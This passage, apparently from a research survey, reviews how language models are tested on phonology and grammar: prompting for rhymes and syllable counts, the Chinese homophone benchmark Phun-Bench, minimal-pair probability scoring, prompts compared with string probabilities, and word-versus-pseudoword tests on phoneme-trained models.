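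It is also uncertain whether the dialogue causes the improvement. Jang and colleagues describe the shortest version of P-CoT as a single exchange between teacher and student, but the shortest rhyme prompt they print has no exchange and no example. It defines rhyming words as words with the same ending sound and requests exactly five different ones, separated by commas. This prompt raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 66.3% to 77.2%, a slightly larger gain than with the full dialogue. For that model, clear instructions seem to have been enough. Mistral-7B gained only five points from the short prompt, so something in the longer prompts helped it. That could be the dialogue, or the fixed opening phrase they require for the answer, which would make the rhymes easier for a scoring program to find.

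For syllables, the dialogue teaches the model to count the vowels in each word and then add the counts. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model normally writes such steps itself before it answers. P-CoT instead puts the steps in the prompt and tells the model to give only the total. Some models may have written out their counts anyway, which could explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gained so much and GPT-4o so little, but Jang and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

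Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, compared prompts with and without written steps more directly, using Modern Greek verse. The models had to classify pairs of rhyming words by the position of the stress and by finer features, such as whether the consonant before the stressed vowel also matches. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o improved from 7.7% to 50.0% accuracy, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 23.1% to 7.7%. According to the abstract, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached its best score, 54%, only with chain of thought, but the results table lists the same score for the plain prompt. The percentages imply that the test had 26 items, so GPT-4o went from two correct answers to thirteen, and most of the smaller differences amount to one or two items. The labels are also specialist terms, so a model could detect a rhyme and still mislabel it.

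### A Chinese test designed to defeat memory

Some developers now train models to write a long chain of reasoning before every answer, and many models let the user switch this "thinking" mode on or off. *Phun-Bench* provides the most detailed comparison of the two modes on phonology. Yue, Shen and Lu designed the test to require more than memorised facts and to make the model solve each item by sound rather than meaning. They chose Chinese partly for its script, as Ji and colleagues did, and partly because many of its characters sound the same.

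The first test checked whether models know basic pronunciation by prompting them for the pinyin of 5,345 characters that have only one reading. On the most common characters, three native speakers scored 98%, and every model except the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, did at least as well. On less common characters, the speakers scored 72%, GPT-4o 99% and DeepSeek-V3 99.8%. Not knowing how the characters are pronounced is therefore seldom the reason a model fails the later tasks.

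The benchmark has four tasks:

- **Homophone recall.** The model sees a four-character idiom in which a program has replaced every character with another that sounds the same, and must restore the original. The disguised string is meaningless and very unlikely to occur in training text.
- **Puns in context.** The model reads a sentence with a pun, picks out the pun and gives the ordinary phrase behind it.
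- **Rhyming sentences.** Given a line from a song, the model writes another that rhymes with it, on the last syllable or on the last two. The prompt lists which sounds count as rhyming, and the model may not reuse the final characters.
- **Similarity.** The model chooses which of four words sounds most like a given word.

The first two columns below show the percentage of idioms and puns restored, and the other columns show the percentage of rhymes that were acceptable.

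| | Idioms | Puns | One-syllable rhyme | Two-syllable rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 15.2 | 34.5 | 39.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.1 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 71.2 | 82.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4 | 78.2 | 81.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 56.3 | 42.2 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| QwQ-32B (thinking) | 80.7 | 57.4 | 83.0 | 43.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 97.7 | 81.3 | 97.0 | 84.8 |
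| People | near 100 | near 100 | – | – |

The human scores come from the same three undergraduates, who answered between 50 and 100 items per setting, and there is no human score for writing rhymes. Even so, the gap on idioms is too large to be due to sampling error. People restored nearly all of the idioms, while GPT-4o missed more than a third, even though it gives the pinyin of common characters more accurately than they do. On puns, nearly every model found the right phrase more than 90% of the time, which mainly requires understanding the sentence, but restored the hidden phrase much less often.

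Thinking closes most of the gap for DeepSeek-R1, but it does not reliably help other models. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B restored nearly four times as many idioms but wrote far fewer acceptable rhymes, because it kept repeating the same sentences. When Yue and colleagues later ran Qwen3-8B in the same mode through an online service, it scored 65% on one-syllable rhymes instead of 12.6%. Changing how the model was run therefore made a 52-point difference, as large as the biggest gain from P-CoT.

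In the similarity task, where guessing gives 25%, the largest Qwen3 model scored 45% with thinking off and 68% with thinking on. Thinking models still scored below people except when the right answer differed from the given word only in tone.

### Does the model go through pinyin?

Yue and colleagues propose that models handle sound through an explicit "sound layer". On this hypothesis a model has no direct link between two words that sound alike, so it converts the first into pinyin and the pinyin into the second. They expect this because training text often puts a word next to its pinyin, but almost never next to a random string of homophones. To test the idea, they prompted the models for each half of the route separately and compared the product of the two accuracies with the accuracy of a direct answer:

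P(pinyin | disguised idiom) × P(idiom | pinyin) ≥ P(idiom | disguised idiom)

For GPT-4o, the left side is 0.996 × 0.946 ≈ 0.94 and the right side is 0.62. The inequality held for all nine combinations of model and mode, on both idioms and puns. Qwen3-8B with thinking off did about five times better by the indirect route. For DeepSeek-R1, the two sides were almost equal because it used the indirect route even when asked to answer directly. In its written reasoning, it spelled out the pinyin of each character and searched for an idiom with that pronunciation before answering. Models also did better on the similarity task when the words were in pinyin, whereas people did worse and complained that the pinyin was hard to read.

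These results show that writing the pinyin helps, but not that a model that answers at once goes through pinyin internally. If GPT-4o did so as reliably as it does in writing, its direct score would be close to 94%. The gap suggests that it often fails to combine the two steps when it can't write the first one down. For single characters, however, DeepSeek-R1, GLM4-9B and Llama-3.2-3B found homophones at least as well directly as through pinyin. Yue and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised these homophones from dictionaries, which list characters by sound.

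### Retrieval plus procedure

A model that must answer at once has to retrieve every pronunciation and compare them within the computation that produces the answer. If it writes the pronunciations first, they become part of its input for later tokens, so it can compare, count or sort the written letters instead of relying only on its internal state. The final score then reflects both how well the model retrieves pronunciations and how well it carries out the steps that follow.

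This makes it harder to keep memory out of a test. A model cannot have memorised the disguised idioms in *Phun-Bench*, but it can have memorised the pinyin of each character and each idiom. If it is allowed to write out its reasoning, it can solve the disguised idioms by recalling both and doing a simple search. Whether that counts as understanding is partly a matter of definition. Yue and colleagues define phonological understanding as the flexible use of such knowledge in new situations. DeepSeek-R1's method meets that definition, though they note that it differs from the intuitive way people judge sounds.

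The visible reasoning contains errors in both retrieving pronunciations and comparing them. In one similarity item, Qwen3-8B retrieved the wrong pronunciation, writing *shēn* for a syllable pronounced *shēng*, and so rejected the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 retrieved the correct pinyin for *qù* and *gǔ* but compared the spelling, treating them as a rhyme because both end in the letter u. In pinyin, the u after q stands for a different vowel, the one in French "tu". Similar spelling can also make a task easier. With thinking on, the largest Qwen3 model chose the right answer 99% of the time when it differed from the given word only in tone, and so had identical letters, but 45% of the time when the difference was in an opening consonant.

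Writing out the steps should matter especially for syllable counts, because models can only count exactly up to a point. According to *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Fable 5 counted items almost without error up to 317, but another leading model managed 89 items separated by commas and only 19 separated by section signs. Syllables have no separators, and the sentence about Grace has 22. Writing each word's syllable count after it turns the problem into addition. But extra reasoning doesn't always help with counting. Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in how far they could count was zero.

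Scores from tests that let the model reason in writing are more useful to someone who needs a correct rhyme or transcription. They are less informative about whether the model links two words by sound before writing anything. Comparing two models can also mislead if only one was allowed to reason in writing.

### Scores for 2026 models

There appear to be no published scores for 2026 models on PhonologyBench or on any other test of English rhyming or syllable counting. The English figures above come from older models, as do the rhyme scores that Plecháč and colleagues published in 2026, so they don't measure how current models perform. The closest recent evidence comes from Japanese and Chinese.

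Koriyama (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion*, tested more than 30 models on converting 3,000 Japanese sentences into kana, characters that spell out sounds almost one for one. Written Japanese mixes kana with Chinese characters, whose readings depend on context. Koriyama counted the wrong, missing and extra kana against a transcription made by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error rate of 0.52% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.53%, about half that of the best conventional program (1.03%). Reasoning was off or set to low, so these models can retrieve pronunciations accurately with little or no reasoning. The figures are not comparable with PhonologyBench's, which count whole words. If errors were independent, an error rate of 0.52% per kana would still put at least one error in about a tenth of 20-kana sentences.

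The form of the prompt mattered here too. In one version, the model wrote the pronunciation of the whole sentence. In the other, it only split the sentence into words and gave a reading for each, and a program then applied regular rules, such as reading the particle *ha* as "wa". Kimi K2.5, a large open model, had an error rate of 4.91% in the first version and 1.35% in the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better without the program, partly because splitting the sentence broke up expressions such as *futari* ("two people"), whose reading as a whole is irregular. Turning on thinking reduced Gemini 3 Flash's error rate from 0.94% to 0.54% but made no real difference to two weaker models.

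*Reasoning or Memorization* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Chinese riddles called *xiehouyu*, many of which turn on a homophone. For example, "Confucius moves house" leads to "nothing but books", which sounds like "nothing but losing" in Chinese because "book" and "lose" are both pronounced *shū*. To rule out memorised answers, linguistics students wrote new riddles, and 243 passed a review. Native speakers chose the right answer from four options 68.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 72.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 64.9% on the new riddles but 95.8% on obscure ones from a dictionary, a gap of 31 points, compared with three points for people.

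Chain-of-thought prompts made no noticeable difference to most of the models Hu and colleagues tried them on, and lowered the scores of two small ones. This may be because the wrong options came from unrelated riddles, so a model could often pick the answer that suited the topic without working out the pun. When Hu and colleagues had three models from 2025 explain such riddles, DeepSeek-R1 identified the right homophone in 85% of the new ones, while Qwen-max and Kimi-k2 each did so in only 67.5%.

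## Asking about language compared with reading probabilities

Rewording a prompt can change a model's score by tens of points, which is one reason to look for measurements that need no prompt. Goriely and Buttery relied on Hu and Levy when they objected to PhonologyBench. Hu and Levy gave six models the same sentences with and without a question, and the question usually made the results worse for grammar and meaning. Researchers have since repeated the comparison on larger and newer models, and asking works better than reading probabilities on some of them.

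### The minimal-pair test

Direct measurement uses only the next-token distributions. For a string such as "Night rhymes with kite", the evaluator adds up the log probabilities of the tokens to get the log probability of the whole string. The negative of this total is the string's surprisal. A single total is hard to interpret because extra tokens and rare words both lower it. A long, correct sentence about card catalogues will therefore score below a short ungrammatical one.

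Minimal pairs remove most of this problem. "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" begin with the same two words, so the terms for those words cancel when one log probability is subtracted from the other. If each word is one token, what remains is

Δ = [log P(has | Every child) − log P(have | Every child)] + [log P(studied | Every child has) − log P(studied | Every child have)]

The model passes if Δ is above zero. Suppose "has" gets a probability of 0.02 and "have" 0.001, and "studied" then gets 0.004 after "has" and 0.002 after "have". The first bracket is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0, and the second is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.7, so the model passes with a margin of 3.7. The second bracket matters because a model could give the wrong verb a slightly higher probability and still pass if the words that follow are sufficiently more probable after the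 right verb. An evaluator who wants to test only the verb can compare just the verb probabilities, such as those of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", where the nearest noun is singular but the subject is plural.

The standard collection of such pairs is BLiMP, which covers 67 types of contrast in English. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) generated new pairs for all 67 types with common, rare and very rare words to test how well the cancellation works. Rare words lowered the log probability of grammatical sentences by about 2.6 per word on average. Yet the accuracy of seven base models (models trained only to predict text) was at most 2.6 percentage points lower with the rarest words than with common ones. The cancellation fails when the contrast depends on the rare word itself. For example, to prefer a correct passive sentence, a model must have learned that the verb can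 take an object, and accuracy on one set of passives fell by 14 points.

Passing also shows only that the model prefers the correct member of that kind of pair. MultiBLiMP extends the method to 101 languages, but *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) points out that the benchmark's Ukrainian pairs test only subject–verb agreement, which current models already handle well.

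### Hu and Levy's four experiments

Hu and Levy turn the example about the keys into a question by presenting the phrase as the start of a sentence and asking what word is most likely to come next. If a model answered such questions perfectly, it would give "is" and "are" the same probabilities whether they were answers to the question or continuations of the bare phrase. But its training does not ensure this.

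They tested three Flan-T5 models from Google, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and three OpenAI models: text-curie-001, a version of GPT-3, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both versions of GPT-3.5. Each experiment compared the direct measurement with three prompts without worked examples. The first prompt asked a short question and then gave the text. The second was an instruction that addressed the model as a helpful writing assistant. The third gave the text first and asked about it afterwards, which put more words between the text and the answer than the first prompt did.

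In the first experiment, the models predicted the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 passages from news articles published in March 2023, after the models' training. They were scored on the log probability they gave the actual last word. The second experiment used 395 sentence pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and tested whether the model gave the plausible ending a higher probability.

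The other two experiments tested grammar with 735 minimal pairs, 390 from BLiMP and 345 from a similar collection called SyntaxGym. In one, Hu and Levy showed the model a single sentence and asked whether it was a good sentence of English. In the other, they showed it both sentences of a pair, asked which was better, and averaged the results over the two possible orders. They compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, "Yes" and "No" or "1" and "2", so they never had to interpret a freely written reply. Any difference from the direct measurement therefore came from the question itself, whereas PhonologyBench's scores also depend on how the model writes out its answer.

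For single sentences they reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good sentences that the model accepts and the share of bad ones that it rejects:

balanced accuracy = ½ (accepted good / all good + rejected bad / all bad)

A model that always prefers "Yes" accepts every good sentence and rejects no bad one, so it scores 50%.

Measuring probabilities directly gave the best result in nearly every case. Among the exceptions, the smallest Flan-T5 predicted words better when instructed to, and the two davinci models did relatively well on the archer sentences when asked the longest question. Every model that scored above chance on single sentences did better when the prompt showed both sentences in a pair.

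Hu and Levy also checked whether the two kinds of measurement agreed item by item. For each grammatical pair, they calculated the difference in log probability between the two sentences and the corresponding difference between the answers, then correlated these differences across pairs. The correlation was weaker for tasks less like predicting a word and for prompts less like the bare text. It was high for some combinations of task and prompt, but never close to perfect.

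The single-sentence experiment favors the direct method, which only has to rank the good sentence above the bad one. The prompted method has to judge each sentence correctly on its own, with "Yes" more probable than "No" for the good sentence and less probable for the bad one. A model with a general preference for "Yes" would fail the prompted test even if "Yes" was always more probable after good sentences than after bad ones. The experiment that shows both sentences at once is fairer, and the direct method was generally ahead there too. Flan-T5 also complicates the comparison because it does not process text strictly from left to right. Hu and Levy approximated its sentence probabilities by hiding one word at a time and adding up the log probabilities of the hidden words.

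In a small follow-up in Mandarin, text-davinci-003 chose the better of two sentences about 80% of the time when asked, but gave the better one a higher probability only 60% of the time. Hu and Levy suspect that a model trained mostly on English scores an isolated Chinese sentence poorly and benefits from the additional Chinese in the prompt. If so, scoring a sentence without context can also be an unfamiliar task for a model.

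Hu and Levy conclude only that a poor result from a prompt does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge, and they do not recommend abandoning prompts. They acknowledge that they tested only a small set of models, with three kinds of prompt and no worked examples. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models at the time.

### A dispute over eighty sentences

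An exchange about whether language models have learned English grammar showed how much results can depend on the method. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT whether sentences were grammatically correct. They used 80 sentences, ten for each of eight constructions, half of them grammatical, and asked about each one ten times. The models were right 57% of the time and answered "yes" 75% of the time. text-davinci-003 answered "yes" 89% of the time, so it was almost perfect on grammatical sentences and wrong about most ungrammatical ones. Eighty native speakers asked the same question were far better at rejecting the ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

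They also objected that the models kept changing their answers, whereas people did so less as the test went on. The models' answers changed about 22% of the time from one repetition to the next. Chat programs normally pick each word at random according to its probability, so some variation is expected. A model that always gave one answer a probability of 0.87 would change its reply at about that rate (2 × 0.87 × 0.13 ≈ 0.23). Ten repetitions give a rough estimate of that probability, which the evaluator could have read directly.

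Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They wrote a matching counterpart for each of the 80 sentences and compared probabilities. On this test, the two davinci models scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "the athlete who the restaurant had hired". People scored only 47% on centre embedding. The more improbable a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the less likely people were to accept it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

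Hu and colleagues then prompted the models again with the wording that the human participants had seen, which asked for one of two letters. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of the four models they tested. This clearer request was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to score higher than the human participants, but the davinci models still scored near chance.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued in *Reply to Hu et al* that the new test had replaced the original task with an easier one. People had judged single sentences, and whether a sentence breaks a rule does not depend on what it is compared with. They reasoned that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they could find classified 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about the same as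 asking the models directly. They also found a flaw in the scoring of the new prompts: when one model continued a sentence and ended with the letter "C", Hu and colleagues counted this as a correct "C".

The cut-off test is weak evidence about grammar. Total surprisal grows with length, and one of the grammatical sentences has 26 words, so even a model that never made a grammatical error would assign it higher total surprisal than many short, ungrammatical sentences. But Leivada and colleagues are right that a minimal pair shows only which of two items a model treats as more probable, not whether it treats either as acceptable. A model can give "kite" a higher probability than "kit" as a rhyme for "night" without having any standard for what counts as a rhyme.

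Part of the disagreement comes from the answer key. The original test counts "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of that type. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* examines the same problem in another set of sentences, for which it collected ratings from 120 people. Critics had compared GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 only with ideal judgments on those sentences.

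### Do the answers reflect the model's own probabilities?

If a model's answers to questions about two sentences draw on whatever determines the probabilities it assigns them, those answers should match its own probabilities more closely than another model's. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used eight prompts and 1,048 minimal pairs, 670 from BLiMP and 378 from examples in a linguistics journal. Some prompts asked which sentence was grammatical, and others asked which one the model would be more likely to produce.

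When the prompt showed both sentences, Song and colleagues used each pair in both orders, p₁ with the good sentence first and p₂ with it second, and measured the preference as

Δmeta = ½ { [log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)] + [log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)] }

A constant bias toward the answer "1" raises the first bracket and lowers the second by the same amount, so it does not affect the result.

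A model's answers could correlate with its own probabilities simply because both are correct, so a correlation alone would not show that the model draws on those probabilities when it answers. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model with closely related ones. The most revealing comparisons are between versions of OLMo, an open model, trained on the same data in different orders. These versions have learned nearly the same things, so if one version's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched another version's probabilities, privileged access would be a plausible explanation.

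They found no such advantage. On the 294 pairs that divided the models, an OLMo model's answers had an average correlation of 0.13 with its own probabilities and 0.14 with those of other OLMo models. On all the pairs, both figures were 0.36. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in ordinary, nonsensical and random text, also found no advantage. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this is a null result and that larger commercial models might behave differently.

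The two methods also agreed less than their accuracy would suggest. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 means that two methods agree only as often as their overall rates predict and 1 means that they always agree. Two hypothetical methods that are each right 85% of the time would agree on 74.5% of items if their errors were unrelated, and on about 81% if their kappa were 0.25. So the prompt and the probabilities were often wrong about different sentences, and an evaluator can't use one score to predict the other for a particular item.

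Song and colleagues found that models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when tested by comparing probabilities, while larger models were more accurate when asked directly. Their analysis defines a model's real knowledge as its string probabilities, which fits poorly with the largest models' higher accuracy when asked.

### Recent models for which asking works better

Results from 2026 strengthen that pattern. White and Arase scored their pairs in three ways. They compared the probabilities of the bare sentences, the probabilities of the same sentences after a statement that the next sentence is grammatically acceptable, and the probabilities of "Yes" when the model was asked whether each sentence was acceptable. The second method follows *How to Make the Most of LLMs’ Grammatical Knowledge* (2024), which put sentences into a template to direct the model towards grammar.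 The third counts a pair as correct if "Yes" is more probable for the good sentence than for the bad one, so a general bias towards "Yes" does not affect the score. The table gives the percentage of correct pairs. "Chat" marks models trained further to follow instructions.

| | Bare sentence | After the statement | Yes/No question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3 | 78.8 | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 78.1 | 80.7 | 73.0 |
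| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, chat | 58.9 | 66.2 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 76.4 | 81.1 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6 | 79.5 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, chat | 75.2 | 78.0 | 87.2 |

The most striking case is Gemma 4 31B, whose chat version scores barely above chance when judged by the probabilities of bare sentences but has the highest score in the table when asked. Someone who saw only the first score would conclude that further training had destroyed most of the model's grammar. White and Arase suggest that, after this training, the probability of a bare sentence partly reflects how the model expects a dialogue to look. They also say that further training consistently lowers accuracy on bare sentences, but their figures show a small rise for Llama and only a slight drop for Qwen. The effect therefore seems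 to depend on how each developer trained its model.

Putting the acceptability statement first raised the score of every model in the table, without requiring any answer. Hu and Levy's warning therefore also applies to string probabilities, since a poor result from them doesn't conclusively show that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, examined why asking a model can work better than reading its probabilities. He tested 17 chat models, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, on which word in a sentence should be stressed. If the question is "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer should stress "senator", not "book". Pasternak wrote 282 sentence pairs and marked the stress with capitals, bold, italics and similar devices. He compared string probabilities with a forced choice between the two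 sentences and with yes-or-no questions about each.

All 17 models assigned higher probability to the right emphasis more often than chance. Small models did much worse when asked directly, but Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% and 91.7% on two versions of the forced choice, well above its score from probabilities, and Qwen3.5 27B reached 91.3%. Pasternak attributes this to chat models seldom putting words in bold or capitals without a reason, which distorts the probabilities of such sentences. In a forced choice, the model only has to read the marks, not produce them.

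He tested this by replacing the usual marks around the stressed word with random strings of symbols, which any model would be unlikely to produce. Both methods became less accurate, but the accuracy of string probabilities fell more, even after he adjusted for their higher initial accuracy in many models. Forced choice was significantly better in 12 combinations of model and prompt, up from five with the usual marks. The explanation is still incomplete, because both sentences in a pair contain the marks, so a low probability for the marks in general should mostly cancel out. The probability would have to depend on which word is marked, and the experiment does not show how.

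The yes-or-no questions gave poor results throughout, even though Pasternak's scoring removes any general bias towards "yes". White and Arase had much more success with such questions. This may be because they tested grammar, and a grammatical error is visible from the sentence alone. Both of Pasternak's sentences are acceptable English, and only the context makes one better.

Some recent evidence favours probabilities over prompts. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Probability versus Prompting*, compared the two methods on Hindi and Korean sentences in which an early choice of polite or familiar language must match a later form. They report a clear advantage for probabilities, and larger models tested by prompt did no better than smaller ones tested by probability. That last comparison changes both the model and the method, so it can't isolate the effect of either. Still, the results suggest that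 the reversal seen in English may not extend to every language.

An evaluator can sometimes detect more with probes than with string probabilities. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probabilities did better overall, but probes did better on some BLiMP contrasts in nearly every model. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found only moderate correlations between probe scores and log probabilities.

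The objection to PhonologyBench's prompts is most convincing for small models such as Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, since models of that size have generally done worse when asked about language than when their probabilities are read. It is less convincing for GPT-4 and Claude-3-Sonnet, because large chat models often judge grammar at least as well when asked. However, the prompts that do well in these studies offer a choice between two answers. Counting every syllable in a sentence is much more demanding, and no study of grammar shows that large models can do such tasks without losing accuracy. The two methods still have to be compared on material about sound.

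### What evaluators lose without token probabilities

To calculate the probability of a string that the model did not write, an evaluator needs the probability of every token in it. Anyone can obtain these from a model whose weights are public, but users of a commercial service can obtain them only if the provider returns them. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped providing the log probabilities of arbitrary tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct two days before a conference accepted their paper in 2023. In 2025, Song and colleagues restricted their study to open models because most commercial ones did not provide the necessary numbers. The 2026 comparisons by Pasternak and by White and Arase also used only models with public weights.

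Some tests need only partial access to a model's probabilities. If a service lists the few most probable tokens at each step, an evaluator can compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and often those of "is" and "are". The comparison fails if either word is missing from the list, which is likely with the rarer words that a rhyme test would need. The list also covers only tokens the model might write next in its reply, so it does not give the probability of a complete sentence supplied by the evaluator.

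If the service returns only text, the evaluator can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, as Dentella and colleagues did. This works tolerably well for yes-or-no questions. With 100 repetitions, the 95% margin of error around a share of 75% is about 8 percentage points. Sampling soon becomes impractical for less probable outputs. Two continuations with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 would appear about 10 and 20 times in 10,000 samples. A short sentence with a log probability of −20 would appear about once in 500 million samples.

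The evaluator also cannot see how strong each preference is. A bare answer of "1" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so correlations like those of Hu and Levy can be calculated only with a great deal of sampling. Results are harder to repeat as well, because the provider can change or withdraw the model.

These restrictions affect which models researchers study. The three strongest models in PhonologyBench were all commercial, so the providers decide how far outsiders can check whether the models' probabilities contain more information about sound than their answers do. Researchers who want to compare the methods therefore turn to open models, many of them small. Small models are the worst at answering questions, so these studies are likely to find a wider gap between answers and probabilities than studies of the strongest models would.

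## Testing sound patterns through a model's probabilities

Reading a model's probabilities avoids the need to ask it a question, but it leaves another problem for testing sound patterns, because ordinary language models assign probabilities to spellings. Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model has learned that an English word can begin with /bl/ but not with /bn/. The evaluator could compare the probabilities of "blick" and "bnick", an invented minimal pair in which only "blick" could be English. But a model that gives "blick" the higher probability may have learned only that the letter l often follows b and that n hardly ever does.

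### Why researchers train models on phonemes

If a string's probability measured sound alone, "phone" and "fone" would score the same. Strictly speaking, the probability of a pronunciation is the total for all the spellings that a reader would pronounce that way:

P(/blɪk/) = P("blick") + P("blik") + P("blicke") + …

Nobody can list every spelling of an invented word. Spelling can also mislead. Many English words begin with the letters "kn" but none with the sounds /kn/, so a test with spelled strings could suggest that a model accepts a sound sequence that English forbids. The tokeniser might also split "bnick" into "b" and "nick", which could raise the string's probability because "nick" is a fairly common word.

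Researchers who want to study phonology through probabilities therefore usually train new models on transcriptions. They run text through a G2P program, remove the spaces and, in the simplest design, make each phoneme a token, so that "the cat sat" becomes ð ə k æ t s æ t. *From Babble to Words* (Goriely, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2024) did this with the corpus of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on no more text than a child might plausibly encounter. *IPA-CHILDES & G2P+* (2025) extended phoneme-based training to 11 languages, using transcripts of speech around young children.

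These models avoid the problem of spelling, but PhonologyBench tests different models. Their results show what a network can learn from a sequence of phonemes that someone else has already identified, not what GPT-4 learned about sound from writing. The transcriptions also differ from speech, since the G2P program removes variation in accent and makes some mistakes.

### Real words against invented ones

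In a lexical decision task, psychologists show people a string such as "monding" and ask whether it is a word. For language models, the task becomes a minimal pair of a real word and a similar invented one, called a pseudoword.

In *BabySLM*, Lavechin, Sy and colleagues (2023) built a test of this kind from words in transcripts of speech around children. They used a program called Wuggy to generate pseudowords with a similar syllable structure, so "hello" is paired with "lello", "pello" and "sero", all written in phonemes. Some phonemes and phoneme pairs are more common than others, so a model could pick the real word from these frequencies alone. To prevent this, they kept a word only if some of its pseudowords were more probable than the word by these counts and others were less probable, and they balanced the two groups. This produced more than 90,000 pairs for about 18,000 words.

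An LSTM, an older type of neural network, chose the real word 75.4% of the time after training on the phonemes of 1.2 million words of conversation between parents and children. It needed about 150,000 words of training to do better than chance. A model trained on audio of the same conversations scored 56.8%, and another trained on 1,024 hours of recordings from family homes scored 49.5%. Developers of speech models still use this type of test. *GSLM2* (2026), for example, uses spoken pairs of words and pseudowords.

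*Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (Ku and Pierrehumbert, 2026) scored 17,706 of the BabySLM pairs with a model that only counts which phonemes follow which two others. The real word had the more typical three-phoneme sequences in 70.3% of the pairs. A program with no vocabulary could therefore score about 70%, which makes the 75.4% less impressive. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2025) reports that the phoneme-trained GPT-2 models in *From Babble to Words* scored about 70% with multi-phoneme tokens and nearly 90% with single phonemes. Only the single-phoneme score is clearly higher than such counts could achieve.

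Ku and Pierrehumbert then built a stricter test. In about half of its 4,129 pairs, the word and the pseudoword have nearly equal scores for their three-phoneme sequences, as "pencil" and "blaver" do. In the other half, called "Inverted", they paired words that have unusual sequences with pseudowords that have very common ones, such as "gestalt" with "plation". They trained small BERT-type models, which predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides, on 10 million and 100 million words. On the matched pairs whose real word consisted of several tokens, the models' accuracy was 77% to 82%. On the Inverted pairs, it was 48% to 51% after training on 10 million words. After training on 100 million, the model trained on ordinary spelling stayed at 50%, but the three trained on phonemes fell to between 40% and 44%.

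Ku and Pierrehumbert conclude that these probabilities reflect how familiar the sounds are more than whether the string is a word. This is a problem for measuring vocabulary but closer to a success for measuring phonotactics, the restrictions on which sounds can follow which, since a preference for "plation" over "gestalt" is a preference for typical English sequences. The models may still have learned some words. A model that relied entirely on the three-phoneme counts would choose the pseudoword in every Inverted pair and score 0%. These models scored higher, so something else must have favoured the real words, but the test can't separate the two influences.

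A high score on spelled words isn't evidence that a model has learned about sound either. In *Small Language Models Also Work With Small Vocabularies*, Bunzeck, Duran and colleagues (2024) trained small Llama models on 100 million words, split into either letters or phonemes. The letter model gave the real word a higher probability than the pseudoword in 99.0% of pairs. The phoneme model did so in 68.2%, or 63.8% without spaces between words. The comparison isn't exact because they generated separate pseudowords for the two models. Still, the letter model did far better without any phonetic symbols in its training data, presumably because letter patterns identify English words very reliably. The paper raises the same objection to PhonologyBench as Goriely and Buttery, but a model trained on spelling would get a nearly perfect score on the paper's own lexical test without any phonology.

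### Finding words in a stream of phonemes

Goriely and Buttery wanted a test that works in many languages and needs no invented words, so they chose word segmentation, the task of finding where words begin and end in continuous speech. Infants have to solve this task without spaces between words. The test relies on an old observation that the next sound is harder to predict at the start of a word than in the middle. For example, it is easy to predict after "eleph" but hard after "elephant", because almost any word could follow.

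They trained GPT-2 models on transcripts of speech around children in 31 languages. The training data marked where each utterance ended but not where words did. Since some languages had very little data, they trained four sets of models:

| Set | Parameters | Training data, in words | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 400,000 | about 20,000 | 31 |
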